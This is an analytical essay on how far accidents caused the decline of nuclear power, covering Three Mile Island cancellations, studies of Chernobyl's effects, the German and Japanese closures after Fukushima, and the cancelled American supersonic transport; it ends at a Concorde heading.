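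Time gives the same order figures for 1973, 1978 and 1979. The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman add, in the online analysis *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. The government study cannot be used to check this claim, because it stops in 1982 and does not say when each cancelled plant was ordered. If the claim is right, all 13 reactors ordered from 1975 to 1978 were cancelled, and for decades afterwards every reactor that entered service in the United States had been ordered at least five years before the accident.

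Published totals of cancellations differ. In the table, 52 of the 100 cancellations came before 1979. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013), which counts all cancellations between 1960 and 2010, puts the share at 40 percent. The two figures agree if utilities cancelled about 30 more reactors after 1982, since 52 is 40 percent of 130. A total of 130 would also be just over half of the 251 reactors ordered, consistent with Hultman and Koomey's statement that utilities cancelled more than half.

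Other figures are wrong or use a different definition. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, repeats a claim that utilities cancelled nearly 100 orders after Three Mile Island and finished only one reactor. The 100 appears to be the government's total for 1972 to 1982, and more than half of those cancellations came before the accident. But Poberejsky and Gex count 94 reactors at some stage of construction in 1979, of which utilities completed 52.

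### Why utilities cancelled

The government study took the reasons for each cancellation from state regulators' written decisions if the plant had cost more than $50 million, and otherwise from the utility's answers. Most plants were cancelled for more than one reason.

Utilities cited slower growth in demand for 52 of the 100 units. In 1972 the industry's regional councils expected summer peak demand to grow by 7.7 to 9.9 percent a year, depending on the region. The 1973 oil embargo then raised fuel costs and electricity prices and slowed the economy. By 1978, the year before the accident, the forecasts had fallen to between 3.3 and 6 percent, and by 1981 to between 1.8 and 4.2 percent. Demand doubles in nine years if it grows by 8 percent a year, but takes almost eighteen at 4 percent, so a utility could find that it had ordered a reactor a decade too early. Plants already under way left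 the industry with too much capacity. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at the peak. According to Koomey and Hultman, this margin jumped to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and stayed above about 30 percent until 1984.

Difficulty in raising money contributed to 44 cancellations and was the only reason for five of them. Privately owned utilities raised 30 percent of their capital from outside investors in 1965 and 53 percent in 1980. Over the same period, the share of companies with good credit ratings fell from 89 to 37 percent. Most utility shares also traded below book value, so a company that sold new shares to pay for a reactor reduced the value of its existing ones. Reactors were the obvious projects to drop because they cost more than coal plants, took longer to build, and had costs that were harder to predict.

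For 18 units, utilities said another source, usually coal, had become cheaper. Time reported that the average time to build a nuclear plant had risen from about seven years in 1970 to twelve in 1980, and that the cost had more than doubled. The industry had rushed into large reactors before it had much experience with smaller ones, and Koomey and Hultman note that many projects began construction with as little as a tenth of the design complete.

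Regulatory changes contributed to 38 cancellations. The Energy Information Administration thought that these changes alone could not justify a cancellation, but that they lengthened construction and raised costs, which made slow demand growth and scarce capital harder to bear. Many of the changes came before the accident. A 1976 California law barred new nuclear sites until the federal government had dealt with nuclear waste, and it led a utility to drop two reactors, Stanislaus 1 and 2, in 1979.

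These explanations come from the utilities themselves, which had good reason to blame the economy rather than their own judgement because regulators decided whether customers should pay for an abandoned plant. The study therefore checked the explanations against industry data, and the falling forecasts and credit ratings do support them. It also found that utilities cited most reasons about equally often throughout the eleven years, and only competition from cheaper sources became more common. If the accident had been decisive, utilities would probably have cited regulation much more often after 1979.

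### Reactors already under construction

The Three Mile Island accident probably harmed half-built plants most. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no operating licences for ten months, then required utilities to complete emergency evacuation plans before it would license a plant. Koomey and Hultman, who doubt that the accident caused the industry's decline, accept that it raised costs and delayed some reactors. They found that the quickest reactors begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build. The shortest construction time rose sharply for reactors begun in 1973 and peaked for those begun in 1974. These reactors would have been well under construction in 1979, and utilities may have had to alter finished work. Koomey and Hultman call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because utilities with too much capacity were also deliberately slowing construction.

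The cost of a delay also depends on interest rates, which reached about 20 percent around 1980. A utility that had spent $1 billion on a nearly finished plant and had to wait ten months for a licence would pay about $83 million in interest at 10 percent, and about $167 million at 20 percent. In this example, the accident caused the wait, and unrelated interest rates doubled its cost. The utility would have paid much less without either of them, so the loss cannot be cleanly divided between the two.

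Poberejsky and Gex argue that the accident caused a large share of the cancellations. They point out that 40 percent of cancellations came before it and 60 percent after. They also count 32 reactors cancelled during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before the accident. Until 1980, the government study likewise records no cancellation of a plant on which construction had started. Some of this change would have happened without the accident. Utilities had already cancelled many of the projects that existed only on paper and were no longer ordering new ones, so most of the projects left to cancel were further along.

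Sunk costs usually lead owners to keep equipment they would not buy again, but this effect was also weaker here than it appears. A utility that cancelled a plant could start recovering much of its spending through higher electricity rates and deduct the loss from its taxable income. If it recovered the money over ten years, the most common arrangement, its investors bore only about a quarter to a third of the loss. The Energy Information Administration concluded that the tax rules encouraged utilities to cancel plants at more advanced stages than they otherwise would have. It also thought that many of the cancelled reactors would have been worth finishing for the country as a whole, because they would have replaced power from expensive oil and gas.

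Poberejsky and Gex estimate that the United States would have about 200 more reactors today if the accident had not happened. They use a method called synthetic control, which combines data from other countries into a hypothetical United States that matches the real one up to 1979, and treats any later gap between the two as the effect of the accident. The estimate is hard to believe. The United States had 93 reactors operating in 2023, and 200 more would make 293, but utilities had ordered only 251 in all. Even if utilities had finished every reactor and never closed any, they would have needed another 42 orders, and in the four years before the accident they were placing about three a year. The method can match countries on the number of reactors built and still miss a collapse in orders that had not yet reduced construction.

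### Separating a trigger from an underlying decline

A technology that loses favour after an accident may already have been losing it. The trend before the accident can show this, preferably in a measure that responds quickly to a change of mind, such as new orders. American utilities ordered an average of 36 reactors a year from 1972 to 1974 and just over three a year from 1975 to 1978. About nine-tenths of the fall therefore came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which can have prevented only the few orders a year that remained.

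The accident may have had more effect on cancellations than on new orders. Utilities canceled 38 reactors from 1975 to 1978 and 48 from 1979 to 1982, or 17 and 24 percent of the orders standing at the start of each period. At the earlier rate, they would have canceled about 34 in the second period, about 14 fewer than they did. As an estimate of the accident's effect, 14 is too high if soaring interest rates account for part of the rise, and too low if the accident also led to cancellations after 1982. The estimate would also be higher if the calculation left out reactors already running, which utilities could no longer cancel.

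The next step is to look at places or products that the event did not affect:

effect = (change where the event mattered) − (change where it did not).

If orders fall by eight where there was an accident and by four in a similar place without one, the accident caused four of the eight, provided that orders in both places would otherwise have fallen by the same amount. Fossil-fuel plants faced the same slump in demand and the same lenders as reactors, yet utilities cancelled only 39 of them between 1972 and 1982, compared with 100 reactors. Something specific to nuclear power therefore led to more cancellations, but it had been doing so since 1972, seven years before the accident, and the high cost and long construction time of reactors would explain it.

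Comparisons with other countries give mixed evidence about the accident's effect. France had 31 reactors under construction a year after the accident and 22 more in planning. But Koomey and Hultman point out that France, Germany and Britain also had delays and rising costs without a comparable accident. Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, argues that American costs rose because of policy choices, since some countries avoided a similar rise. He may be right, but American policy was changing both before and after 1979, so his argument does not show that the accident was responsible.

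Utilities that already had reactors behaved differently from new buyers. If the accident had convinced operators that reactors were too dangerous or expensive to run, they would have closed the ones they had, but a year later 72 still had operating licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut three that missed its new requirements and let another 15 that missed the deadline keep running. Utilities went on to finish 52 more, as one would expect after they had spent so much on them. The accident therefore did not make most reactors unprofitable to run, but a slump in the value of new plants would have produced the same difference without an accident.

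### Studies across countries

Csereklyei (2014), in *Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy*, compared the capacity of the reactors on which 31 countries began construction each year from 1965 to 2009. She examined three accidents rated five or higher on the seven-point international scale: Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, Three Mile Island, and Chernobyl. She found that neither Lucens nor Three Mile Island reduced construction starts worldwide, although Three Mile Island had a lasting effect in the United States. Her estimate of the American effect is probably too large. Construction starts follow orders by several years, so some of the drop after 1979 must have happened because utilities stopped placing orders in 1975.

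In a 2013 working paper, Csereklyei notes that construction starts around the world had already fallen markedly from 1977, and describes a study by Fuhrmann (2012) that found that both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl reduced reactor construction. Fuhrmann estimated the chance that a country builds at all, whereas Csereklyei measured how much capacity it began. Such studies usually represent an accident by a variable that is zero before the event and one afterwards, which also picks up anything else that changed at about the same time, such as the second oil shock.

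After Three Mile Island, Sweden held a referendum and decided to phase out nuclear power by 2010. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt, whose work Csereklyei summarises, concluded that the referendum would not have happened without the accident. But the Swedish government then let operators load fuel into new reactors and build others, and it did not speed up the phaseout after Chernobyl despite intense public pressure.

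Chernobyl was a far worse accident. On 26 April 1986 a reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded and burned, releasing radioactive material for about nine days. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary paper, estimated its effect in 34 countries that had ever had a nuclear plant. Their equation is

y = β × Post + controls + γ + ε,

where y is the yearly change in a country's number of operating reactors, Post is 1 after Chernobyl and 0 before, γ is a constant for each country, and ε is the part that the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β is the average change in yearly growth after the accident.

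| Controls | All 34 countries | 15 democracies | 19 other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.70 | 0.01 |
| Income per person | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Each country's own trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

Every estimate except the 0.01 is statistically significant. The growth of nuclear power clearly slowed, especially in democracies, but the equation has no group of countries that Chernobyl did not affect, so its estimate of Chernobyl's effect is the whole difference between the years before the accident and the years after it. The choice of controls also matters a good deal, since controlling for income more than doubles the estimate for all countries.

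Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* quotes the economists' calculation that Chernobyl reduced the number of nuclear plants worldwide by 389 over 38 years. That number equals the simplest estimate, 0.301, multiplied by 34 countries and 38 years. The calculation therefore assumes that reactors would have kept entering service at the earlier pace until 2024, although that pace reflected orders placed before the slump of the 1970s.

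Using the number of operating reactors as the measure causes the most trouble in the American case. The date when reactor building seems to stop depends on what is counted. Orders collapsed in 1975, construction permits ended after 1979, and the number of running reactors stopped rising after 1986. Counting permits would suggest that Three Mile Island was to blame, and counting running reactors would suggest Chernobyl, but permits and start-ups lag behind orders by years. A reactor ordered in 1973 that took twelve years to build would have started up in 1985, a year before Chernobyl. Utilities never finished any reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, so the number of running reactors was bound to level off soon afterwards, whatever happened in Ukraine. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reads the paper as showing that Chernobyl ended nuclear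 construction in the United States, but the record of orders rules that out.

Chernobyl may still have slowed projects that were under way. Another working paper on the accident, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Such delays could immediately reduce the number of new reactors. Makarin and colleagues also found that after 1986, members of Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies cast more votes against nuclear power, a link that did not exist before. This could help explain why orders did not recover, but not why they had stopped eight years earlier.

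Csereklyei's results are better evidence that Chernobyl mattered, because construction starts respond sooner than the number of running reactors. She found that the accident reduced starts worldwide, but that the effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. Countries that had already built reactors tended to keep building them. Italy shut all four of its plants after a vote in 1987. Finland halted its plans for new construction after Chernobyl but had begun building another reactor by 2005.

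## Nuclear power after Fukushima: closures and restarts

Italy closed four plants after Chernobyl. Germany and Japan stopped much larger fleets after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi, on Japan's north-east coast. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the plant's cooling pumps, and three reactor cores melted. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) cites an estimate that the accident will cost $330 billion to $750 billion over forty years.

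Before the Fukushima accident, Germany and Japan each got at least a quarter of their electricity from reactors. Germany closed all 17 of its reactors by law and has restarted none. Japan had 54 reactors, and by September 2013 none was running, but no law had ended their use. Japanese utilities had restarted 15 by late 2026.

### Germany's phaseout, extension and second phaseout

Germany had decided to give up nuclear power before Fukushima. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated the phaseout, and parliament passed it in 2002. According to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, by the federal office for nuclear waste safety (BASE), the law banned new reactors and capped the electricity each existing reactor could still generate, based on an average lifetime of 32 years. The last reactor would have closed in about 2022.

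Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats kept the ban on new reactors but regarded the existing ones as a bridge to renewable energy. The Climate Bridge's *Germany's Nuclear Phaseout* recounts that in December 2010 the coalition extended the lives of seven reactors by eight years and the other ten by 14. On 14 March 2011, three days after the tsunami, the same government announced a moratorium and a safety review. It shut the seven reactors that had started up by 1980. An eighth, Krümmel, was already off the grid. A law that took effect that August cancelled the extension and barred all eight from restarting. Of the remaining nine, one closed in each of 2015, 2017 and 2019, three at the end of 2021, and the last three on 15 April 2023.

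Fukushima clearly caused the U-turn, since the cost of running German reactors had not changed in those three days. But the accident mostly restored a phase-out that politicians had begun a decade earlier. Reactors lost eight or 14 years compared with the extension, but much less compared with the 2002 law, because a reactor that started up in 1980 would have reached 32 years in 2012 anyway. The final date was 2022 under both the 2002 law and the plan adopted after Fukushima.

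Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave the German government a strong reason to reconsider. Gas deliveries stopped and electricity prices rose sharply while three reactors were still running. The Free Democrats wanted to keep them running well into 2024, while Robert Habeck, the Green economy minister, reluctantly agreed to hold two in reserve until mid-April 2023. According to DW's *Germany and nuclear power*, the Social Democratic chancellor, Olaf Scholz, ended the dispute by ordering all three to run until 15 April 2023. OSW's *It is official*, an analysis from a Polish research centre, calls this delay of three and a half months the government's only adjustment to the phaseout.

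The operators could not load new fuel during the extra months. The economy ministry had argued that it could not get enough fuel for a longer extension. Westinghouse, a supplier, disputed this and said officials had never asked whether it could deliver faster, according to *Ennyi volt, végül csak elismerték* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság. In November 2026 Patrick Graichen, who had been Habeck's state secretary and had opposed keeping the plants, acknowledged that running them after 2023 would have given Germany more electricity at fairly low cost.

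### Japan's idle fleet and the conditions for restarting

Japanese reactors have to stop for inspection about every 13 months. After Fukushima, reactors that stopped for inspection did not start again, and by May 2012 none was running. Two reactors at the Ōi plant ran from July 2012 to September 2013, and then Japan had no nuclear power for almost two years.

Japan replaced its discredited nuclear regulator in 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which issued new safety standards in July 2013. Operators had to prepare for larger earthquakes and tsunamis and install more backup power and cooling. The authority reviews each reactor separately, which can take years. By custom, though not by law, operators also wait for the prefecture's governor and the host town to agree before restarting a reactor.

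Residents can also sue to stop a reactor from operating. In March 2016 a district court ordered Takahama 3 to shut down only a few weeks after it had restarted, and a higher court lifted the order a year later. In December 2017 the Hiroshima High Court barred another reactor, Ikata 3, from operating for most of the following year. An operator could therefore spend heavily on upgrades and satisfy the regulator, but earn nothing from the reactor while a court order kept it shut.

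Sendai 1 became the first reactor to restart under the new standards, in August 2015. The fifteenth was Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, which restarted in January 2026 after 13 years and 10 months offline, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). The local governor had approved the restart two months earlier. The reactor belongs to Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which also owned the wrecked Fukushima Daiichi plant. Paraskova (2026) reports in *Japan's Nuclear Revival Hits a Snag as TEPCO Delays Reactor Restart* that TEPCO has since delayed restarting a second reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa because of a construction problem. Another utility expects to restart its Tomari plant in 2027.

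Fewer than 15 reactors may be running on any given day because of inspections. Genkai 3, for example, was out of service from the end of June to late October 2026, and Fukuoka Now's *Genkai reactor 3 restarts after inspection* reported that Genkai 4 would stop in mid-November. Output is a better measure of the recovery. Power Technology's *Japan's nuclear restarts hit waste management and licensing hurdles, says GlobalData* (2026) gives 101 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) for 2025, a little over a third of the roughly 280 in 2010. Utilities have decided to scrap 21 of the original 54 reactors, including all ten at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants.

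The regulator's review can still stop a planned restart. In January 2026 it emerged that Chūbu Electric Power had falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. The regulator announced in July that the company had also tried to cover up evidence. In September Chūbu's president and chairman resigned, and the company withdrew its application to restart two reactors.

### What closing reactors cost Germany

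Jarvis and colleagues estimated the cost of the ten German reactor closures between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about power plants, demand, fuel prices and weather. They used it to predict how much each plant would have generated in each hour, first with the closures and then with the reactors still running. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of the closures.

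Winters, in *The Unintended Consequences*, an infographic based on the paper, gives yearly averages in TWh. The last column here is the difference.

| Source of electricity | With closures | Without closures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 |
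| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |

Coal replaced about two-thirds of Germany's lost nuclear output, and the closures also reduced the country's net electricity exports. The wholesale price rose by only about 4 percent, but air pollution from the extra coal caused an estimated 1,100 deaths a year. At $7.9 million per death, this cost $8.7 billion a year. More expensive generation added $1.6 billion, climate damage $1.8 billion and illness $0.2 billion, while the lower risk of accidents and smaller amount of waste saved $0.2 billion. The total cost was about $12 billion a year.

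That total depends heavily on the value of a life and the method of estimating pollution. It falls to $6.4 billion if a life is valued at $3 million. When the researchers used readings from pollution monitors instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion. The better figure to use is the range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year in the version of the paper that Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that this version covers 2010 to 2019, and that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost output when the model allowed for faster investment in renewables.

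The table assumes that Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power either way. If the closures encouraged more of it, they cost less. In the 2020 paper, allowing for this reduced the total by $1.8 billion, to $10.4 billion. Mark Delucchi, a researcher at Berkeley, made a broader objection in Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, saying everyone already knew that coal was likely to do more harm than nuclear power, and that the important question was how much nuclear energy the world should have once it stops using fossil fuels. That question can't be answered from the study, but the government was choosing what to do with existing reactors, and coal replaced most of their output.

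An earlier paper, *Germany's Nuclear Phase Out*, examined 2011 to 2013 and described the effects on prices, exports and the fuel mix as modest. The two studies largely agree on prices, but most of the cost in the later one comes from deaths. *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2020) points out that the later study's estimate is too low because it counts deaths only among people living in Germany, while smoke crosses borders.

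The benefits of closing reactors are harder to estimate because they depend on the chance of a rare disaster. Jarvis and colleagues calculated how large that chance would have to be. If closing the reactors costs C a year for T years, and an accident would cost D, closure breaks even when the chance p of an accident over the whole period satisfies

p × D = C × T.

With C at $12 billion a year, T at 21 years and D at $750 billion, the break-even probability p is about one in three. With C at the low end of the published range, about $3.4 billion a year, p is about one in ten. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years, with two disasters on the scale of Chernobyl or Fukushima. At that rate, 17 reactors running for 21 years would have about a 5 percent chance of such a disaster. The closures therefore cost about twice as much as they saved on the low estimate of C,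 and nearly seven times as much on the $12 billion estimate. The case against them is stronger if modern German reactors were safer than the historical average, as seems more likely, and weaker if they were less safe.

Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A*, published a year after the last three reactors closed, reports that renewable output rose by more than 30 TWh, replacing the just under 30 TWh a year lost from nuclear. Fossil-fuel output fell from 210 TWh to about 160, and Germany went from exporting 21 TWh to importing 22. These figures are consistent with the findings above, because reactors that had kept running would have displaced still more coal and gas or reduced the imports. The fall in fossil generation shows that Germany could manage without the reactors, but the consultancy Prognos estimated that keeping them would have made wholesale power 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper in 2024,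 or about 1 percent of a household bill. Across the roughly 460 TWh that Germany used, that adds up to about €1.4 billion a year.

WePlanet (2026), a pro-nuclear group, gives much larger figures, blaming the phaseout for 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 24,000 deaths. It assumes that coal replaced 98 percent of the lost output until 2023, compared with about 65 percent in Jarvis and colleagues' model. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, estimates 230 million tonnes and 5,800 deaths.

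### Higher prices and cold weather in Japan

Japan replaced its nuclear power largely with imported coal, oil and gas, and electricity prices rose most in the regions that had relied most on nuclear power. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these regional differences to study the effect on health. According to a summary by Jarvis and colleagues, they found that higher prices led people to use less energy, which increased deaths in very cold weather. Neidell and colleagues estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of Japan's population. They did not count deaths from the extra air pollution.

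The estimate assumes that people used less electricity because of its price. After the accident the government also asked households to save power, more urgently in regions that had lost the most generating capacity. Some of the people who died may have turned down their heating to help avoid blackouts, and the comparison between regions would attribute their deaths to prices. Those deaths would still be a result of stopping the reactors, but the government could have prevented some of them without restarting any reactors, by asking people to save electricity in other ways.

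### Why Japan could restart and Germany has not

Japanese utilities kept most of their idle reactors licensed, maintained and staffed because they had already paid for the plants and a restart would replace expensive imported fuel. Whether to upgrade an old reactor depended on how long it could then run. If an upgrade costs $1.5 billion and a large reactor then saves $250 million a year in fuel, the owner recovers the money in six years. The upgrade therefore makes sense for a reactor with 20 years left but not for one with five. A reactor half the size would take twelve years to recover the same cost. This helps explain why utilities scrapped many of their oldest and smallest units.

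German owners had no such choice, because the law ended their right to generate power and requires prompt dismantling. *Abrissgenehmigung für Isar 2* (2026), a polemic against the Bavarian government, notes that the law permits delays for good reason. Isar 2, one of the last three reactors to close, received its first dismantling permit in March 2024 and its second and final one in October 2026. The second permit allows the owner, PreussenElektra, to cut up the reactor vessel. PreussenElektra expects to clear the site by 2040. Antenne Bayern's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage* reports that the company's workers are 50 years old on average and that it expects to run short of specialists even for the dismantling.

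In June 2026 a group of former plant managers wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz urging him to restart Germany's reactors. They said that the most recently closed plants could run again if parliament amended the Atomic Energy Act and stopped the dismantling, but that the operators had no interest in returning under the current rules. According to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026), the managers relied on a report written with a pro-nuclear group, which concluded that Germany could bring back up to 14 reactors. The report assumed that dismantling would stop and preparations would begin in January 2027. Continued dismantling brings the cost of a restart closer to that of a new reactor.

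Politics has also kept the German closures in place. ERR's *Endised tippjuhid kutsusid Saksa valitsust üles panema tuumajaamad taas tööle* reports that Merz, a Christian Democrat, called the closures a big mistake in January 2026. But every coalition since 2013, including his, has contained the Social Democrats, who wrote the original phaseout. The far-right Alternative for Germany proposed a return to nuclear power in March 2026, according to CNA's *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026), but the other parties refuse to govern with it. In Japan, the Liberal Democrats, who favour restarts, returned to power in December 2012 and have led every government since.

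Public opinion alone does not explain the difference. In a 2015 survey 81 percent of Germans supported the phaseout, but opinion turned while the last three reactors were still running. In the summer of 2022, during the energy crisis, large majorities wanted them to run past the end of the year, and in a poll for the broadcaster ARD just before they closed, about 59 percent called the phaseout wrong. The government still extended their operation only until 15 April 2023. In a 2024 poll for the price-comparison site Verivox, 51 percent called the phaseout a mistake and 28 percent fully backed it. The 2015 and 2024 surveys asked different questions, so the size of the shift between them is uncertain.

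Fuel prices put more pressure on Japan than on Germany because Japan imports nearly all of its coal, oil and gas, and its grid has no connection to any other country. Germany mines its own lignite and trades electricity with its neighbours, so it could do without its reactors more easily. Japan's energy plan of February 2025 dropped the aim, in place since 2014, of depending on nuclear power as little as possible, partly because the government expected data centres to use more electricity.

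### Reversals in Belgium, the United States and Taiwan

Belgium passed a phaseout law in 2003 and closed five of its seven reactors between 2022 and 2025. Parliament repealed the law in May 2025, and the other two reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, are to run until at least 2035. According to *Auch Belgien zieht die Notbremse*, a partisan German commentary of September 2026 that cites the business newspaper Handelsblatt, the government has stopped some dismantling and is examining whether closed reactors could restart. Keeping Doel 4 and Tihange 3 open required only a new law and a deal with the owner, but restarting the closed reactors would require much more.

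In the United States, owners decided to restart two reactors that had closed for economic reasons. Palisades, in Michigan, stopped in May 2022. Holtec, which had bought the plant to dismantle it, chose to restart it with the help of a federal loan. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission returned it to operating status in August 2025, although workers first had to repair cracked tubes in its steam generators. At Three Mile Island, the undamaged Unit 1 ran for decades after the 1979 accident, until its owner closed it in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap gas. In September 2024 the owner, Constellation, announced that it would restart the reactor and sell the power to Microsoft for 20 years, and it later set a target of 2027 for the restart. Falling revenue had closed both plants, so a buyer or a loan could solve the problem without the public having to forgive an accident.

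Taiwan's last reactor, Maanshan 2, stopped in May 2025, when its 40-year licence expired under a government that had promised to end nuclear power. Days earlier, the opposition-controlled legislature had changed the law to let operators renew expired licences. In August, about three-quarters of those who voted in a referendum supported restarting the plant if the regulator found it safe. The referendum failed because the yes votes fell short of the required quarter of all eligible voters, but the new law still allows the operator to apply to renew the licence.

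## Concorde, the American supersonic transport and the Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines, like electric utilities, buy expensive machines and expect to use them for decades. But a regulator can ground every aircraft of one type at once, so airlines soon have to decide in public whether to fly it again. Air France and British Airways returned the supersonic airliner Concorde to service after a fatal crash, then retired it within two years. Airlines worldwide resumed flying the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, and ordered many more. The American supersonic transport, or SST, which the government paid Boeing to design, never flew. Congress ended the funding in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype, and no accident prompted the decision.

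### The American supersonic transport

President John F. Kennedy announced the American supersonic transport project in June 1963. Britain and France had already agreed to build Concorde together, and Pan American, the best-known American international airline, had just taken options on six. Kennedy wanted a faster aircraft than Concorde, but he warned Congress that engineers might not solve the technical problems, that the aircraft might not be profitable, and that its sonic booms might disturb the public too much. *The Supersonic Transport* (2019), the online copy of a chapter that the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel published in 1974, traces the project's history.

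A sonic boom is the thunder-like noise of the shock waves that an aircraft makes when it flies faster than sound. The boom follows the aircraft for as long as it flies supersonically, and campaigners at the time estimated that it reached people across a strip 40 to 60 miles wide. On a single flight across the United States, a strip 50 miles wide and 2,500 miles long would cover about 4 percent of the 48 adjoining states. Engineers measure the boom as extra air pressure at the ground, in pounds per square foot (psf).

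Boeing's design moved a long way from Kennedy's objectives.

| | Objective in 1963 | Design by 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 350,000 lb | 750,000 lb |
| Boom while cruising | under 1.5 psf | about 2 psf |
| Boom while accelerating | under 2 psf | about 3.5 psf |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and also managed the supersonic transport project, chose Boeing's design in 1967. The design had a swing wing, which would change position in flight. A year later Boeing admitted that the machinery for moving the wing weighed too much. The FAA could accept a less economical aircraft of the original size, accept a larger one with a louder sonic boom, or cancel the project. It chose the larger aircraft, and an official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom."

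The FAA already knew how people reacted to weaker booms. In 1964 it had aircraft fly over Oklahoma City eight times a day for about six months, producing booms that averaged 1.3 psf. Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?* gives the results of a survey of residents, in which about 94 percent had noticed walls or windows rattling and almost four in ten believed the booms had damaged their homes. The share who said they could live with eight booms a day fell from 91 percent to 73 percent during the trial. The FAA cited the 73 percent as vindication, but the other 27 percent amounted to about 80,000 people in a city of 300,000. Residents also filed about 5,000 damage claims and received $218,000 in compensation.

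The boom mattered to the economics because an aircraft that could not fly supersonically over land would save time only on ocean routes. The FAA kept assuming overland flights in many of its market forecasts. In 1963 the Stanford Research Institute, which supplied the market estimates for Kennedy's proposal, had already found no economic justification for the programme. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked at the Department of Transportation, calculated that the SST would burn 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat-mile, about twice as much as a Boeing 747. The department preferred a measure it called "productivity", cruising speed multiplied by seats, by which one SST equalled two 747s. That measure left out fuel, cargo, range and time on the ground. The airlines seemed keener, with 122 orders for the American aircraft according to HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington State history.

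William Shurcliff, a physicist at the Cambridge Electron Accelerator in Massachusetts, organised the first sustained opposition. He founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 with the Harvard biologist John Edsall, and ran it from his home in the evenings. The league grew to about 4,000 members, and a handbook that Shurcliff compiled sold more than 100,000 copies. The league also paid about a third of the cost of the campaign against Concorde in Britain.

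For two years this had little effect on Congress. In early 1969 two groups reviewed the SST for President Richard Nixon, and both opposed it. One, which included the physicist Richard Garwin, recommended ending government support. Nixon went ahead with the program in September. A few months later Congress approved the money by a large margin, although Congressman Henry Reuss had by then forced the release of the other group's documents.

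In 1970 the environment became an election issue, money was tight, and people with inside knowledge testified. Russell Train, who chaired the government's Council on Environmental Quality, said that exhaust from 500 supersonic aircraft could damage the ozone layer, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Garwin told Congress that one SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off at once. He was comparing 125 decibels with 108, a difference of about 50 times in sound energy. Moss's Coalition Against the SST helped to persuade fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman to John Kenneth Galbraith, to publish statements opposing the aircraft.

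| Date | Chamber | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| May 1970 | House | 176–172 for funding |
| 3 December 1970 | Senate | 52–41 against |
| 18 March 1971 | House | 215–204 against |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | 51–46 against |
| 12 May 1971 | House | 201–195 for reviving it |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | 58–37 against reviving it |

The Harvard Crimson's *Senate Defeats SST* covers the two March votes, and Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51* records the House's reversal in May. The Press' *S.S.T. VOTE* (1971) reported the last Senate vote. If six House members and three senators had switched sides in March, the project would have continued. By May it was harder to revive because, according to Time, Boeing had laid off more than 5,000 workers, dispersed its designers and closed the factory where it was building the prototype. NZPA-Reuter's *Fate of S.S.T. in balance* put government spending at about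 $864 million over seven years. Primack and von Hippel credit Shurcliff more than anyone with keeping supersonic airliners from flying over the United States, but they think Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had better uses for the money.

The American supersonic transport (SST) was cancelled before any airline had flown one, so nobody discontinued its use. Only the government had adopted anything, by deciding to fund a design, and it later reversed that decision. It also had less reason to continue than the owner of a finished machine. A utility with a running reactor keeps getting electricity from money it has already spent, whereas an unfinished aeroplane is of no use until somebody pays to complete it. The evidence against the SST came from tests, forecasts and calculations before any accident could happen, so there was no triggering event.

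### Concorde's lost orders and its two operators

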